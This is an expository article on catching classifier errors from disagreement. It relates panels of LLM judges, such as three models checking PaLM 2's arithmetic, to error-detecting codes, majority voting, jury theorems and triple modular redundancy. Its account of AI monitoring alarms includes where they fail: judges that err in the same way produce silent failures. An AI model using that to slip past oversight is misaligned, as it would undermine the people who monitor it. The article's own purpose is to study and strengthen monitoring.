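# Detecting classifier failures from disagreement: error-detecting codes and groups of three checkers

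## Classifiers, missing answer keys and error-detecting codes

A classifier is a person or program that sorts items into a fixed set of categories, such as a doctor who reads scans as healthy or diseased, or a program that marks exam answers right or wrong. The usual way to find out how well a classifier works is to compare its output with the right answers. Often nobody has them, because they cost too much to produce or the questions are too hard for the people in charge. Comparing several classifiers on the same items can still reveal errors, because when two give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Engineers use a closely related principle to catch errors in messages and computer memory. They send or store more symbols than the message needs, then check whether the symbols are consistent with each other.

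Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, studied a small case of this kind. Google's language model PaLM 2 had answered arithmetic problems such as (((−9 − 5 − 0) − (4 + 3 + −5)) − ((3 × 4 × 5) × (7 − −7 × 4))), whose value is −2,116. The researchers showed its answers to three other commercial models, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, and asked each whether the answer was correct. On 281 answers, the three judges agreed 45 times and split 236 times. Somebody who saw only these verdicts and could not do the arithmetic would still know that at least one judge was wrong on each of the 236 answers. The verdicts would not show which judge was wrong, or whether the judges were right on the other 45. The researchers also had an answer key, which the monitoring did not use but which makes it possible to check afterwards how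 much the disagreement had revealed.

Judges that check a system need checking themselves, and a second panel of judges does not help much, since it would need a third. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, finds the same difficulty in Plato's ship of state, where a crew that knows nothing of navigation has to recognise the true pilot, and argues that the chain of checkers can end only at a check that uses nothing beyond the observed answers. A statistical model of how often judges err has settings that somebody must validate. Simply comparing the answers avoids this problem because it has no settings, although it still assumes that right answers exist.

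### Labels, vote patterns and alarms

A classifier gives each item exactly one category, called a label, from a fixed list. In the arithmetic case, the items are PaLM 2's answers and the two labels are A for "incorrect" and B for "correct". "Checker" is another word for a classifier, and a "member" is a classifier that belongs to a group.

The definition is broad. In MT-Bench, a benchmark for language models that grade other language models, a judge decides which of two replies is better. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that the judge has only three labels to choose from ("model a", "model b" and "tie"), however long and subtle the replies are. An examiner who marks essays in whole points from 0 to 100 is a classifier with 101 labels. A student who sits a multiple-choice exam is also a classifier, even though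 "b" means something different in every question, because comparing two answer sheets requires only that both students chose from the same options. Open-ended work, such as writing the essay, falls outside the definition. Disagreement among labels can reveal errors by the graders of such work, but it cannot be used to grade the writer.

An ensemble is a group of classifiers that answer the same items. The answer key, or ground truth, is the list of right labels. Methods based on disagreement assume that a key exists and that whoever monitors the ensemble does not have it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, writes the first half of this assumption as an equation. For an item s, let 1ₛ(A) equal 1 if A is the right label and 0 if it is not, and define 1ₛ(B) in the same way. Then

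1ₛ(A) + 1ₛ(B) = 1,

which means that every item has one right label and only one.

A vote pattern is the ordered list of all members' answers on one item. With the judges in the order Claude Haiku, Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo, the pattern (A, B, A) means that Mistral Large accepted an answer that the other two rejected. The order matters, since (A, B, A) occurred 121 times among the 281 items, while (A, A, B), which also has two As and one B, never occurred. An ensemble of N members with R labels has Rᴺ possible patterns. Three judges with two labels have 2³ = 8 patterns, so eight counters are enough to record how often each one occurs, however long the test is. Two MT-Bench judges with three labels have 3² = 9.

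An alarm is a signal, computed from the answers alone, that at least one member is wrong or falls below a required accuracy. The simplest alarm goes off on any item where the vote is not unanimous; a more elaborate kind uses the vote counts from a whole test. Both kinds can reveal a failure, but neither can show that the judges are right. Two judges who differ on even one item cannot both have perfect scores. If they agree on every item, both may have perfect scores or both may be wrong throughout, and their answers give no reason to favour either possibility. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare their alarm to a smoke detector, which warns of a fire without identifying its cause or putting it out.

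### Error-detecting codes

The general theory behind such checks goes back to the mathematician Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of the laboratories' computers, at the Aberdeen Proving Grounds, had 8,900 relays between them, and two or three failed each day. Hamming (1950) reports in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* that self-checking circuits caught these failures, but the computation then often halted, and nobody was there to attend to it on nights and weekends. An undetected failure would have done more damage, since it would have spoiled every later step of the calculation.

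A code is a set of permitted strings of symbols, called codewords. The sender transmits only codewords, so a receiver who gets any other string knows that something changed on the way. Telegraph operators had long used a crude version of this, putting a word count at the end of each telegram. If the count did not match the message's length, the message had lost or gained a word. Any such scheme misses errors that turn one codeword into another, because the receiver still gets a permitted string.

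How easily this can happen depends on how far apart the codewords are. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 differ in the third and fifth positions, so their distance is 2. Each flipped bit (a 0 or a 1) adds at most 1 to a string's distance from the original. If the smallest distance between any two codewords is d, turning one codeword into another takes at least d errors, so the receiver can detect any combination of d − 1 or fewer errors.

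The parity bit is the simplest useful example. To send 1011, the sender adds one bit, chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. Since 1011 has three 1s, the extra bit is 1 and the codeword is 10111. If the second bit flips in transit, the receiver gets 11111, which has five 1s. No codeword has an odd number of 1s, so the receiver detects an error. If the last bit flips as well, the receiver gets 11110, which has four 1s, and detects nothing. The closest codewords differ in two bits, so the code always detects a single error, but it misses every double error because two flips keep the number of 1s even.

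A repetition code sends every symbol several times. With two copies, 0 becomes 00 and 1 becomes 11, so the second copy is the parity bit for a one-bit message. With three copies, the codewords are 000 and 111. One or two errors produce one of the six three-bit strings that are not codewords, so the receiver can detect them. Three errors turn one codeword into the other and go undetected. In the standard textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay sends this code through a channel that flips each bit independently with probability 0.1. At least one of the three copies flips with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and all three flip with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Of every 271 damaged triplets, then, about 270 can be detected and one cannot.

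If the receiver gets 010, at least one bit must have flipped, because the sender transmits only 000 or 111. But the receiver can't be certain which of the two was sent. Either the sender transmitted 000 and the middle bit flipped, or the sender transmitted 111 and the first and third bits flipped. The first explanation requires fewer errors, but the second is the true one in MacKay's worked transmission.

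### From codes to classifiers

An ensemble fits this scheme if an item's true label is the message and each member's answer is one copy of it. A member's mistake is then a flipped bit. With A as 0 and B as 1, the unanimous patterns (A, A, A) and (B, B, B) are the codewords 000 and 111, and every split vote is a string that error-free transmission could not produce. The table shows the judges' verdicts on PaLM 2 in these terms, using counts from Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues. Its last two columns come from the answer key, which a monitor would not have.

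| Vote pattern | Received word | Items | True label A ("incorrect") | True label B ("correct") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, A) | 000, codeword | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| (A, A, B) | 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B, A) | 010 | 121 | 113 | 8 |
| (B, A, A) | 100 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| (B, B, A) | 110 | 87 | 72 | 15 |
| (B, A, B) | 101 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (A, B, B) | 011 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| (B, B, B) | 111, codeword | 33 | 15 | 18 |

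The word 010 is the most common, and it arose in both possible ways. On 113 items, PaLM 2's answer was wrong and only Mistral Large missed the error. On the other 8, the answer was right, but Claude Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both rejected it. The bottom row shows the 33 answers that all three judges accepted, 15 of which were wrong. Comparing the judges could not catch those 15 errors, because that requires at least one judge to be correct. An item on which every member gives the same wrong answer is called a silent failure, and it corresponds to three flipped bits.

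Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues briefly drew the comparison with error-correcting codes in 2024, applying it to the counts for a whole test rather than to single items. They suggested that some sets of counts could not come from any real test of two-label classifiers, so a monitor might recognise a forged summary much as a receiver recognises a string that is not a codeword. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) compared logical consistency among judges to a code that can detect only some bit errors, because judges who agree may still be wrong. The repetition code is the simplest way to make the comparison exact for a single item.

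### Where the analogy is loose

A code has a sender who knows the message and turns it into a codeword. An ensemble has no such sender, because each classifier labels the item separately and nobody encodes the true label. People who do not know the true labels can therefore use only repetition, and each additional copy requires another classifier to label the whole test. More efficient codes need check digits computed from the message. Hamming's seven-digit code, for example, has four message digits and three check digits, and it uses far fewer digits than sending the message three times. Each check digit depends on several message digits, so only someone who already knows the four message digits can work out the check digits.

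The missing sender also weakens what a split vote proves. The word 010 proves damage because the sender must have transmitted 000 or 111, but a split vote proves a mistake only if the item has a right label. The human experts whose judgments make up MT-Bench agree with one another about 80% of the time, and some of their disagreements over which of two replies is better may have no right answer. In *Logical Consistency*, Corrada-Emmanuel therefore concludes from an alarm only that no possible answer key would have all the members meeting the required accuracy. People who know the subject have to determine whether the members or the test is at fault.

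The noise also differs. MacKay's channel flips every bit at the same rate, whether it is a 0 or a 1. Among the judges of PaLM 2, error rates varied with the judge and with whether the answer was right. Mistral Large accepted 211 of the 237 wrong answers (89%) and rejected only 1 of the 44 right ones, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted 11% of the wrong answers and rejected 52% of the right ones. Items with the same true label can also differ in difficulty, and a hard one may mislead several judges at once. The channel's figure of one undetected triplet in a thousand is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, a calculation that is valid only because the three flips are independent. Applying it to three judges who read the same item would require evidence that their errors are independent too.

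## Why one correct member is enough to expose a wrong one

Comparing the three judges of PaLM 2 missed mistakes on only 15 answers, the ones that all three judged wrongly. It missed no others because, when an item has exactly one right label, a correct judge and a wrong one must give it different labels.

Call the right label t. A member is right if it answers t and wrong if it answers anything else, and the alarm goes off when any two members give different answers. Then:

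1. If members disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Two right members would both have answered t, so their answers would have been the same.
2. If one member is right and another is wrong, they disagree. The right member answered t and the wrong one answered something else, so the alarm goes off.
3. An error escapes the alarm only if all members give the same wrong answer. When no alarm goes off, all members have given one answer. If any of them is wrong, that answer is not t, so they are all wrong in the same way.

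These proofs don't use probabilities, so they hold whether the members' errors are related or independent, and nobody needs to know how accurate any member is. A group of two is enough. The correct member can change from item to item and can be a poor classifier overall. Mistral Large, for example, accepted most of PaLM 2's wrong answers, but it exposed the other two judges' errors on the eight right answers that it alone accepted.

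Extra members help by making it more likely that at least one is right. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo were both wrong on 26 items, and comparing their verdicts could not have revealed these errors. Claude Haiku was right on 11 of those items, so the panel of three missed the remaining 15. Adding a member can never create a new silent failure among the existing members' errors, because a silent failure requires every member to be wrong.

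### All the ways three members can vote

If the right label is A, the eight vote patterns of three members with two labels divide as follows.

| Vote pattern | Wrong members | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A, A) | none | no |
| (A, A, B) | third | yes |
| (A, B, A) | second | yes |
| (B, A, A) | first | yes |
| (A, B, B) | second and third | yes |
| (B, A, B) | first and third | yes |
| (B, B, A) | first and second | yes |
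| (B, B, B) | all three | no |

Seven patterns contain an error, and six of them set off the alarm. If the right label is B, the same table applies with the letters swapped, and (A, A, A) is the silent failure.

With two labels, each item has only one wrong answer, so members that are all wrong must agree. A split vote therefore also proves that at least one member is right. With three or more labels, members can all be wrong and still disagree. Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency* lists an MT-Bench comparison in which human experts rated replies from the models Alpaca 13B and Vicuna 13B as a tie, while the benchmark's authors preferred Alpaca's reply and GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's. Measured against the experts, both graders were wrong.

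N members choosing from R labels can all be wrong in (R − 1)ᴺ ways, of which only R − 1 are unanimous and so raise no alarm. For three judges with three labels, that is eight ways, two of them unanimous. A correct member guarantees an alarm whenever another member is wrong, but with three or more labels the alarm can also go off when every member is wrong. The number of patterns doesn't measure how often each occurs, and all the members may choose the same tempting wrong label.

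### Questions with two acceptable answers

Software engineers rely on the same argument when they test compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. In differential testing, they compile one program with several compilers, run the results and compare the output. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* how they used Csmith, which generates random C programs, to find and report more than 325 compiler bugs. They did not need to know in advance what any of the programs should print. More recently, Regehr (2026) reports that CCC, a compiler written by the AI model Claude, mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith.

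The comparison proves a bug only if the program has exactly one correct result, and many C programs don't have one. For example, the 1999 C standard lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments, so the same program can print different numbers when built with two correct compilers. Yang and colleagues count 52 such unspecified behaviours in the standard, and 191 undefined ones, such as overflowing a signed integer, that leave a program with no meaning. Most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding both kinds. Even then, its users can compare only compilers that agree on details such as the number of bits in an integer.

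When a question has two acceptable answers, disagreement no longer proves an error, but a correct member still exposes a wrong one. Suppose that A and B are both acceptable and C is not. The votes (A, B) set off a false alarm. The votes (A, C) set off a justified one, since an acceptable answer always differs from an unacceptable one. An error still goes undetected only when both members vote C. Ambiguous questions therefore waste a monitor's time but don't hide any additional mistakes. Where the acceptable answers are known to be equivalent, as with 0.5 and 1/2, the monitor can avoid the false alarms by treating them as one label.

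Free text is harder to check for agreement because two good replies rarely match word for word. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares the probabilities that several models assign to the same reply. Its procedure tends to abstain when the models' probabilities overlap little.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a question is ambiguous until the checkers disagree. Regehr (2011), in *split vote!*, asked a mailing list of C experts about a short program that had split four compilers two against two. Two more compilers made it three against three. The program compared −3 with a one-bit number equal to 0. GCC, KCC and CompCert treated this as an ordinary comparison, in which −3 is smaller, and printed 0. Clang and the Intel and Microsoft compilers first converted −3 to an unsigned number, which made it very large, and printed 1.

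In a blog post on the case, Regehr wrote that either the program was ambiguous or three of the six compilers were wrong. He was fairly sure that 0 was correct, and Clang's developers soon changed their compiler to print it. Readers who knew the standard then pointed out that it was unclear whether the usual conversion rule covered this kind of expression. One of them, who was involved in revising the standard, wrote that the next version would remove the ambiguity in favour of 0. The split vote had exposed a real problem, but people had to read the standard to find that part of the problem was its failure to settle what the program should print.

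### Wrong keys, abstentions and copies

The proofs refer to the right label, which may differ from the one in an answer key. The alarm doesn't use the key, so a mistake in the key doesn't affect it, though the mistake would mislead anyone who later used the key to assess the alarm. The problem is more serious when the right answer is missing from the list of options, because every member that answers is then wrong and a unanimous vote is always a silent failure.

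A monitor who has a key but doubts it can treat the key as one more member, as Corrada-Emmanuel suggests in *No-Knowledge Alarms*. Another MT-Bench comparison set a reply from GPT-4 against one from Claude v1. The benchmark's creators and GPT-4, acting as a judge, both chose GPT-4's reply, so comparing the two graders raises no alarm. The key, which comes from a vote of human experts, marks Claude's reply as better. Adding it produces a split, and if the question has one right answer, either the key or both graders must be wrong. The key is somewhat suspect because its labels depend on how the votes are weighted. For example, where one expert preferred the first reply and another called a tie, the first reply won. If the key had been wrong in the same way as the graders, adding it would have revealed nothing.

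The three claims cover only the members that answered, because a member that abstains gives no label. Suppose the right label is A, the first member abstains and the other two answer B. The alarm stays off, even though the first member might have answered A if it hadn't abstained. The monitor could count "no answer" as an extra label, which would set off the alarm here. But this would also set off the alarm when one member correctly answers A, another abstains and no member is wrong, so an abstention is a reason to check an item but not evidence of an error.

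All three claims still hold if one member copies another, because none of them requires the members to be independent. But if the third member always repeats the first, the group of three detects exactly the errors that the first two would detect. *The problem with differential testing* (Cuoq, 2013) describes what may be an example. Cuoq wrote a program to search for multiplications whose result changes if the computer rounds it twice, first to a longer format and then to a shorter one, instead of once. Such cases should have been easy to find, but the program printed none. Cuoq first suspected his own code, then compiled it with a second compiler and got the same result.

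The machine instructions showed that both compilers, GCC and Clang, had reduced the test to a check of whether a number differs from itself. Ordinary numbers never do, so the program could never report a case. Cuoq noticed the failure only because he expected some output. The two compilers appeared to share LLVM, the component that generates machine code, so a single bug could have caused both errors. Yang and colleagues had never seen two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output on a Csmith program, but Csmith did not then generate the kind of decimal arithmetic that Cuoq was testing.

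### What an alarm leaves open and when silence is proof

An alarm does not show which member is wrong, because the votes (A, B) would be the same in either case. With three possible labels, the correct one could be C, in which case both members are wrong. Trusting the majority requires a further assumption about which errors are likely.

A unanimous vote is just as ambiguous unless we already know that at least one member is right on that item. If one is, they all are, because they gave the same answer. Knowing that a member is usually right does not help, because the proof needs a right answer on that particular item. We can conclude even less from agreement on whole tests, where a monitor may require only that each member get more than half of the items right. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that members that fall short in similar ways might not set off the alarm.

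### Learners that answer only when all candidates agree

Some learning methods replace the missing knowledge with the assumption that one of a set of candidate rules, or hypotheses, is right about everything. Each hypothesis assigns a label to every possible item. If all of them give an item the same label, that label must then be correct.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a framework for learners that may say "I don't know" but may not make mistakes. When the learner abstains, it finds out the right answer. For a finite set of hypotheses and noise-free answers, a simple rule works. The learner compares the labels that all remaining hypotheses give an item. If they agree, it gives that label. If they disagree, it abstains and uses the right answer to discard every hypothesis that got the item wrong.

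Their example is a bar with one instigator, who starts a fight unless the one peacemaker is also there. The learner has to predict whether a given group of patrons will fight, without knowing who has which role. With three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cy, there are six ways to assign the roles, and each is a hypothesis. Suppose Ann and Bob come in. Only two of the six hypotheses predict a fight, so the learner abstains. A fight breaks out, which means that Cy is the peacemaker and either Ann or Bob is the instigator. If Bob and Cy come next, both remaining hypotheses predict peace, so the learner can predict it with certainty although it has never seen that group. If Ann then comes alone, the two hypotheses disagree, and the outcome shows who the instigator is.

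Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis and never the true one, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses abstains at most |H| − 1 times. With ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 89 times. A learner without hypotheses might have to memorise all 1,024 possible groups one by one. The learner with hypotheses also has an advantage over an ensemble without an answer key, whose monitor is not given the right label after an alarm and so cannot discard the wrong members.

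The limit of |H| − 1 can still be very large. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a problem in which exactly one string of n bits has the label "+" and all others have "−". Until the "+" string appears, each new string might be it, so a learner that must never err may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times, or 1,023 times for ten bits. A learner that is allowed one mistake can answer "−" every time until its mistake reveals the "+" string.

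Allowing one mistake helps with any finite set H of hypotheses. Sayedi and colleagues let the learner follow the majority when fewer than √|H| hypotheses dissent, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention before the mistake eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before it. Only the dissenters survive the mistake, so fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish with the unanimous rule. It abstains at most 2√|H| times in total, and adjusting the threshold as it goes reduces this to about √(2|H|). With 5,000 hypotheses, one permitted mistake cuts the worst case from 4,999 abstentions to about 100.

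El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, study a learner that receives all its labelled examples in advance. Their rule, the consistent selective strategy, starts with a set of hypotheses, keeps every one that fits the examples, and classifies a new item only if all of those kept agree. If the true hypothesis was in the original set, it fits the examples and is kept, so every classification the learner makes is correct.

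No other rule with this guarantee can classify more items than the unanimous rule, which abstains exactly when surviving hypotheses disagree. If another rule classified such an item, its answer would contradict at least one of those hypotheses. That hypothesis could be the true one, since it fits everything the learner has seen, so the answer could be wrong.

Here the price is the share of items that the learner refuses to classify. For a finite set of |F| hypotheses and m examples drawn at random from the same source as the later items, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share it does classify is at least

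1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, so the learner classifies at least 92.8% of items. The guarantee falls to 27.7% if there are only 100 examples, or to 30.4% if there are still 1,000 examples but 1,000 hypotheses.

A learner with infinitely many hypotheses may have to refuse everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for rules that separate points in a plane with a straight line. They place the items on two arcs that bulge towards each other, one for each label. All the lines that fit the examples agree inside the polygon whose corners are the examples on one arc, but the arc meets the polygon only at those corners. For almost any new point on the arc, some line fits all the examples but puts that point on the wrong side. The share of items the learner can classify is therefore zero, however many examples it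 has. This is a worst case, and they also prove useful guarantees for more ordinary data, such as points drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions.

Later work avoids such paralysis by allowing some mistakes. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies a stream of ordinary items into which an adversary inserts difficult ones, always with correct labels. The learner may abstain on the inserted items without penalty but cannot tell which they are. It abstains when either label would leave many possibilities open, and otherwise chooses the label that leaves more. If the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, a learner can keep both its mistakes and its needless abstentions to the order of √(dT), where T is the number of items and d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of items that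 the hypotheses can label in every possible combination. For d = 1 and 10,000 items, that is 100 of each, up to a constant factor. For some sets of hypotheses, no learner can improve on both counts by more than a constant factor.

All these guarantees depend on the true rule being among the candidates. If fights in the bar depend on the football results instead, all the remaining hypotheses may agree on a wrong prediction, and the learner will output it without signalling any uncertainty. The learner can detect that its assumption was false only if the answers it observes eliminate every hypothesis. Li and colleagues accept that predictions need not be accurate in this case, and leave learning without a true candidate as an open problem.

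## Detecting an error versus correcting it

Hamming wanted codes that would let a computer correct an error and carry on, instead of halting until somebody repaired it. A split vote in a panel of checkers raises the same choice, because either a person can examine the item or a rule can pick one of the answers.

The three-copy repetition code, whose codewords 000 and 111 are a distance of 3 apart, can be used either to detect errors or to correct them. A receiver that rejects every word except 000 and 111 detects up to two flipped bits. A receiver that replaces each word with the nearest codeword corrects any one flipped bit, but it turns two flips into a wrong message. No rule can correct all one-bit errors and also detect all two-bit errors, because a word such as 110 can result from one flip in 111 or two flips in 000.

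Longer codes can correct some errors and detect more. To correct up to t errors and still detect up to e, where e is at least t, a code needs a minimum distance of t + e + 1, so that a word with e errors is more than t away from every wrong codeword. Hamming pointed out that a code with distance 5 can correct two errors, correct one and detect up to three, or detect four and correct none.

### Unanimity or majority

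For three checkers, the detecting receiver corresponds to accepting only unanimous answers and flagging the rest, and the correcting receiver to majority voting. Suppose there are two labels and each checker errs on 10% of items, independently of the others.

| Wrong members | Probability | Unanimity rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9³ = 0.729 | accepts the right answer | right |
| 1 | 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243 | flags the item | right |
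| 2 | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 | flags the item | wrong |
| 3 | 0.1³ = 0.001 | accepts a wrong answer | wrong |

The unanimity rule accepts a right answer on 72.9% of items, accepts a wrong answer on 0.1% and flags the other 27.0%. Majority voting is right on 97.2% of items. In a test of 1,000 items, majority voting would make about 28 mistakes instead of one, but nobody would have to examine the 270 items that the unanimity rule flags.

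On those 270 items, the majority is right 243 times, or 90%, which is no better than a single checker. This is true for any error rate p, because two opposing votes in effect cancel and leave one. One member is wrong with probability 3p(1 − p)² and two are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the odds that a two-to-one majority is right are (1 − p) to p. At an error rate of 10%, examining a split item is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than ten times as much as the examination.

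Flagging an item is useful only if a person or system can act on the flag. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that, when unsure of a road sign, can check GPS data or ask the driver to take over. They also note that a classifier that rejects everything makes no errors but is useless.

Flagging disagreement can help even when majority voting adds little. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents attempted each task three times. Taking the majority answer improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong step tended to commit an agent to a wrong answer. Accepting only unanimous answers raised accuracy on the accepted answers by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, to 87–88%, but left 38–46% of tasks unanswered. About one accepted answer in eight was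 still wrong, which is more than would be expected if the errors were independent.

With more members, a monitor can accept large majorities and flag narrow ones. The next table gives the results for two labels and independent errors at the same 10% rate.

| Members | Votes needed to accept | Right answer accepted | Flagged | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
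| 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 94.8% | 4.9% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.0% | 40.9% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 4 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 0% | 0.86% |

Requiring four votes out of five flags fewer than a third as many items as requiring three out of three. It also accepts fewer than half as many wrong answers, but it needs two more checkers.

### What the third checker adds

An old rule for sailors was to take one clock or three to sea, but never two, because if two clocks disagree, the sailor can't tell which is wrong. If one of three checkers disagrees with the other two, it is the wrong one, provided that at most one checker is wrong.

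With two labels, the votes can't show whether at most one member is wrong, because any split vote could also come from two members making the same error. With three or more labels, the votes sometimes show that at least two members are wrong. For example, if the three members vote A, B and C, at most one can be right, and there is no majority to follow.

More labels also make silent failures rarer, provided that wrong answers are spread evenly. All three members are wrong with probability p³. Whatever wrong label the first chooses, the second matches it with probability 1/(R − 1), where R is the number of labels, and so does the third. The silent failure rate is therefore

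p³ × 1/(R − 1) × 1/(R − 1) = p³/(R − 1)².

At p = 0.1, all three members give the same wrong label on one item in 1,000 with two labels, one in 9,000 with four and one in 81,000 with ten. Having more labels also helps majority voting, because two wrong members can choose different labels. With four labels, a wrong answer gets at least two votes on 0.98% of items, compared with 2.8% with two labels, and another 1.8% of items have no majority.

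Wrong answers are seldom spread so evenly, because some mistakes are easier to make than others. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) uses a model in which a share s of each member's errors falls on one particular wrong answer. If each member errs with probability p and errors are otherwise independent, all three choose that answer with probability (sp)³. For s = 0.8 and p = 0.1, this is about one item in 2,000, regardless of the number of labels.

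Liu also tested a panel of language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, and found that all of them gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of questions. If three models were always wrong but chose evenly and independently among the nine wrong options, they would all give the same answer on only 1/81 of questions, or 1.2%. The formula with (R − 1)² can greatly underestimate how often models share a wrong answer.

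### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the theorem with these premises:

- The group chooses between two answers by majority vote, and one of them is correct.
- Every member has the same probability of being right, and it is greater than one half.
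- Whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are.

The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the group, for odd sizes, and approaches 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of five 68.3% and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each member is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

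The theorem does not extend to unanimity. If eleven independent members are each right 90% of the time, all eleven are right on only 31% of items, and this share shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

When the members are not equally good, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best member alone. Among the judges of PaLM 2, the majority was right on 175 of the 281 answers (62%), while GPT-4 Turbo alone was right on 232 (83%). Mistral Large was right on only 69 (25%), and it was in the majority in 83 of the 91 split votes that the majority got wrong. Somebody without the answer key could not work out these accuracies from a single split vote, and would need further assumptions to estimate them from all the votes.

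A common variant of the theorem requires independence only among items with the same true answer, but it also requires each member to be right more than half the time on both kinds of item. Of the three judges, only Claude Haiku met the accuracy requirement.

Independence is also hard to secure. A secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another, but they have still heard the same witnesses. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. Among cases with such a witness, the jurors' remaining errors might be independent, but most jurors would probably be wrong, so the premise of competence would fail instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore rejects the conclusion that very large groups are infallible, but defends versions of the claim that larger groups do better.

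### Triple modular redundancy

Engineers adopted majority voting to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann proposed running three copies of a machine on the same input and taking the output that at least two of them produce. If each copy errs independently at rate η, the majority errs at rate 3η² − 2η³, which is again 0.028 for η = 0.1.

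The component that counts the votes can fail too. If it reverses the result at rate ε, the overall error rate becomes

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each copy has an error rate of η = 0.1 and the voter has an error rate of ε = 0.08, the combined error rate is 0.08 + 0.84 × 0.028 = 0.104, slightly worse than that of a single copy. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeating the procedure drives the error rate towards one half, which makes the output worthless.

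In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) applied the scheme to permanent breakdowns. They considered a computer with a 37% chance of completing its task without a failure. Running three copies of the whole computer and taking a vote would lower that chance to 31%, because each copy is more likely to fail than not. They proposed dividing the computer into small modules, each much more reliable than the whole, and voting after every module. With 67 modules and voting circuits that work 99.9% of the time, the chance of success rises to 95%.

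The computer of the Saturn V rocket used triple modular redundancy in its logic section, but a majority vote can hide a broken module. If one of three copies always gives the wrong output, the vote is right only when both of the others are. If those two are each right 90% of the time, independently, the vote is right 81% of the time, which is worse than using one of them alone. According to NASA, a circuit called a disagreement detector signalled the ground equipment whenever the three inputs to a voter differed, so that engineers could find hidden failures before launch. A panel of checkers can likewise follow the majority and record every split vote.

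### Classifiers that answer different questions

Members that all answer the same question can form only a repetition code. If they answer different questions about the same item, they can form a more elaborate code. Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, give each class a codeword and train one binary classifier to predict each bit. Training requires labeled examples, but the trained classifiers can then be applied to unlabeled items.

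Their recipe for four classes produces seven-bit codewords, shown here for a program that recognises animals.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sheep | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each column defines one classifier's task. For example, the first classifier separates cats from the other animals, and the fifth separates cats and dogs from horses and sheep. Any two codewords differ in four places, so the code can correct one error and detect two.

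Suppose the seven classifiers produce 1000111. This differs from the codeword for "dog" in one place and from the others in at least three, so the program answers "dog". If they produce 0000000, the result differs from the codewords for "dog", "horse" and "sheep" in three places each and from the codeword for "cat" in all seven. The classifiers' answers contradict one another, since a 0 from the fourth means "dog", a 0 from the sixth means "horse" and a 0 from the seventh means "sheep". If the animal is one of the four, at least three classifiers are wrong. The animal could also be one that has no codeword, such as a goat.

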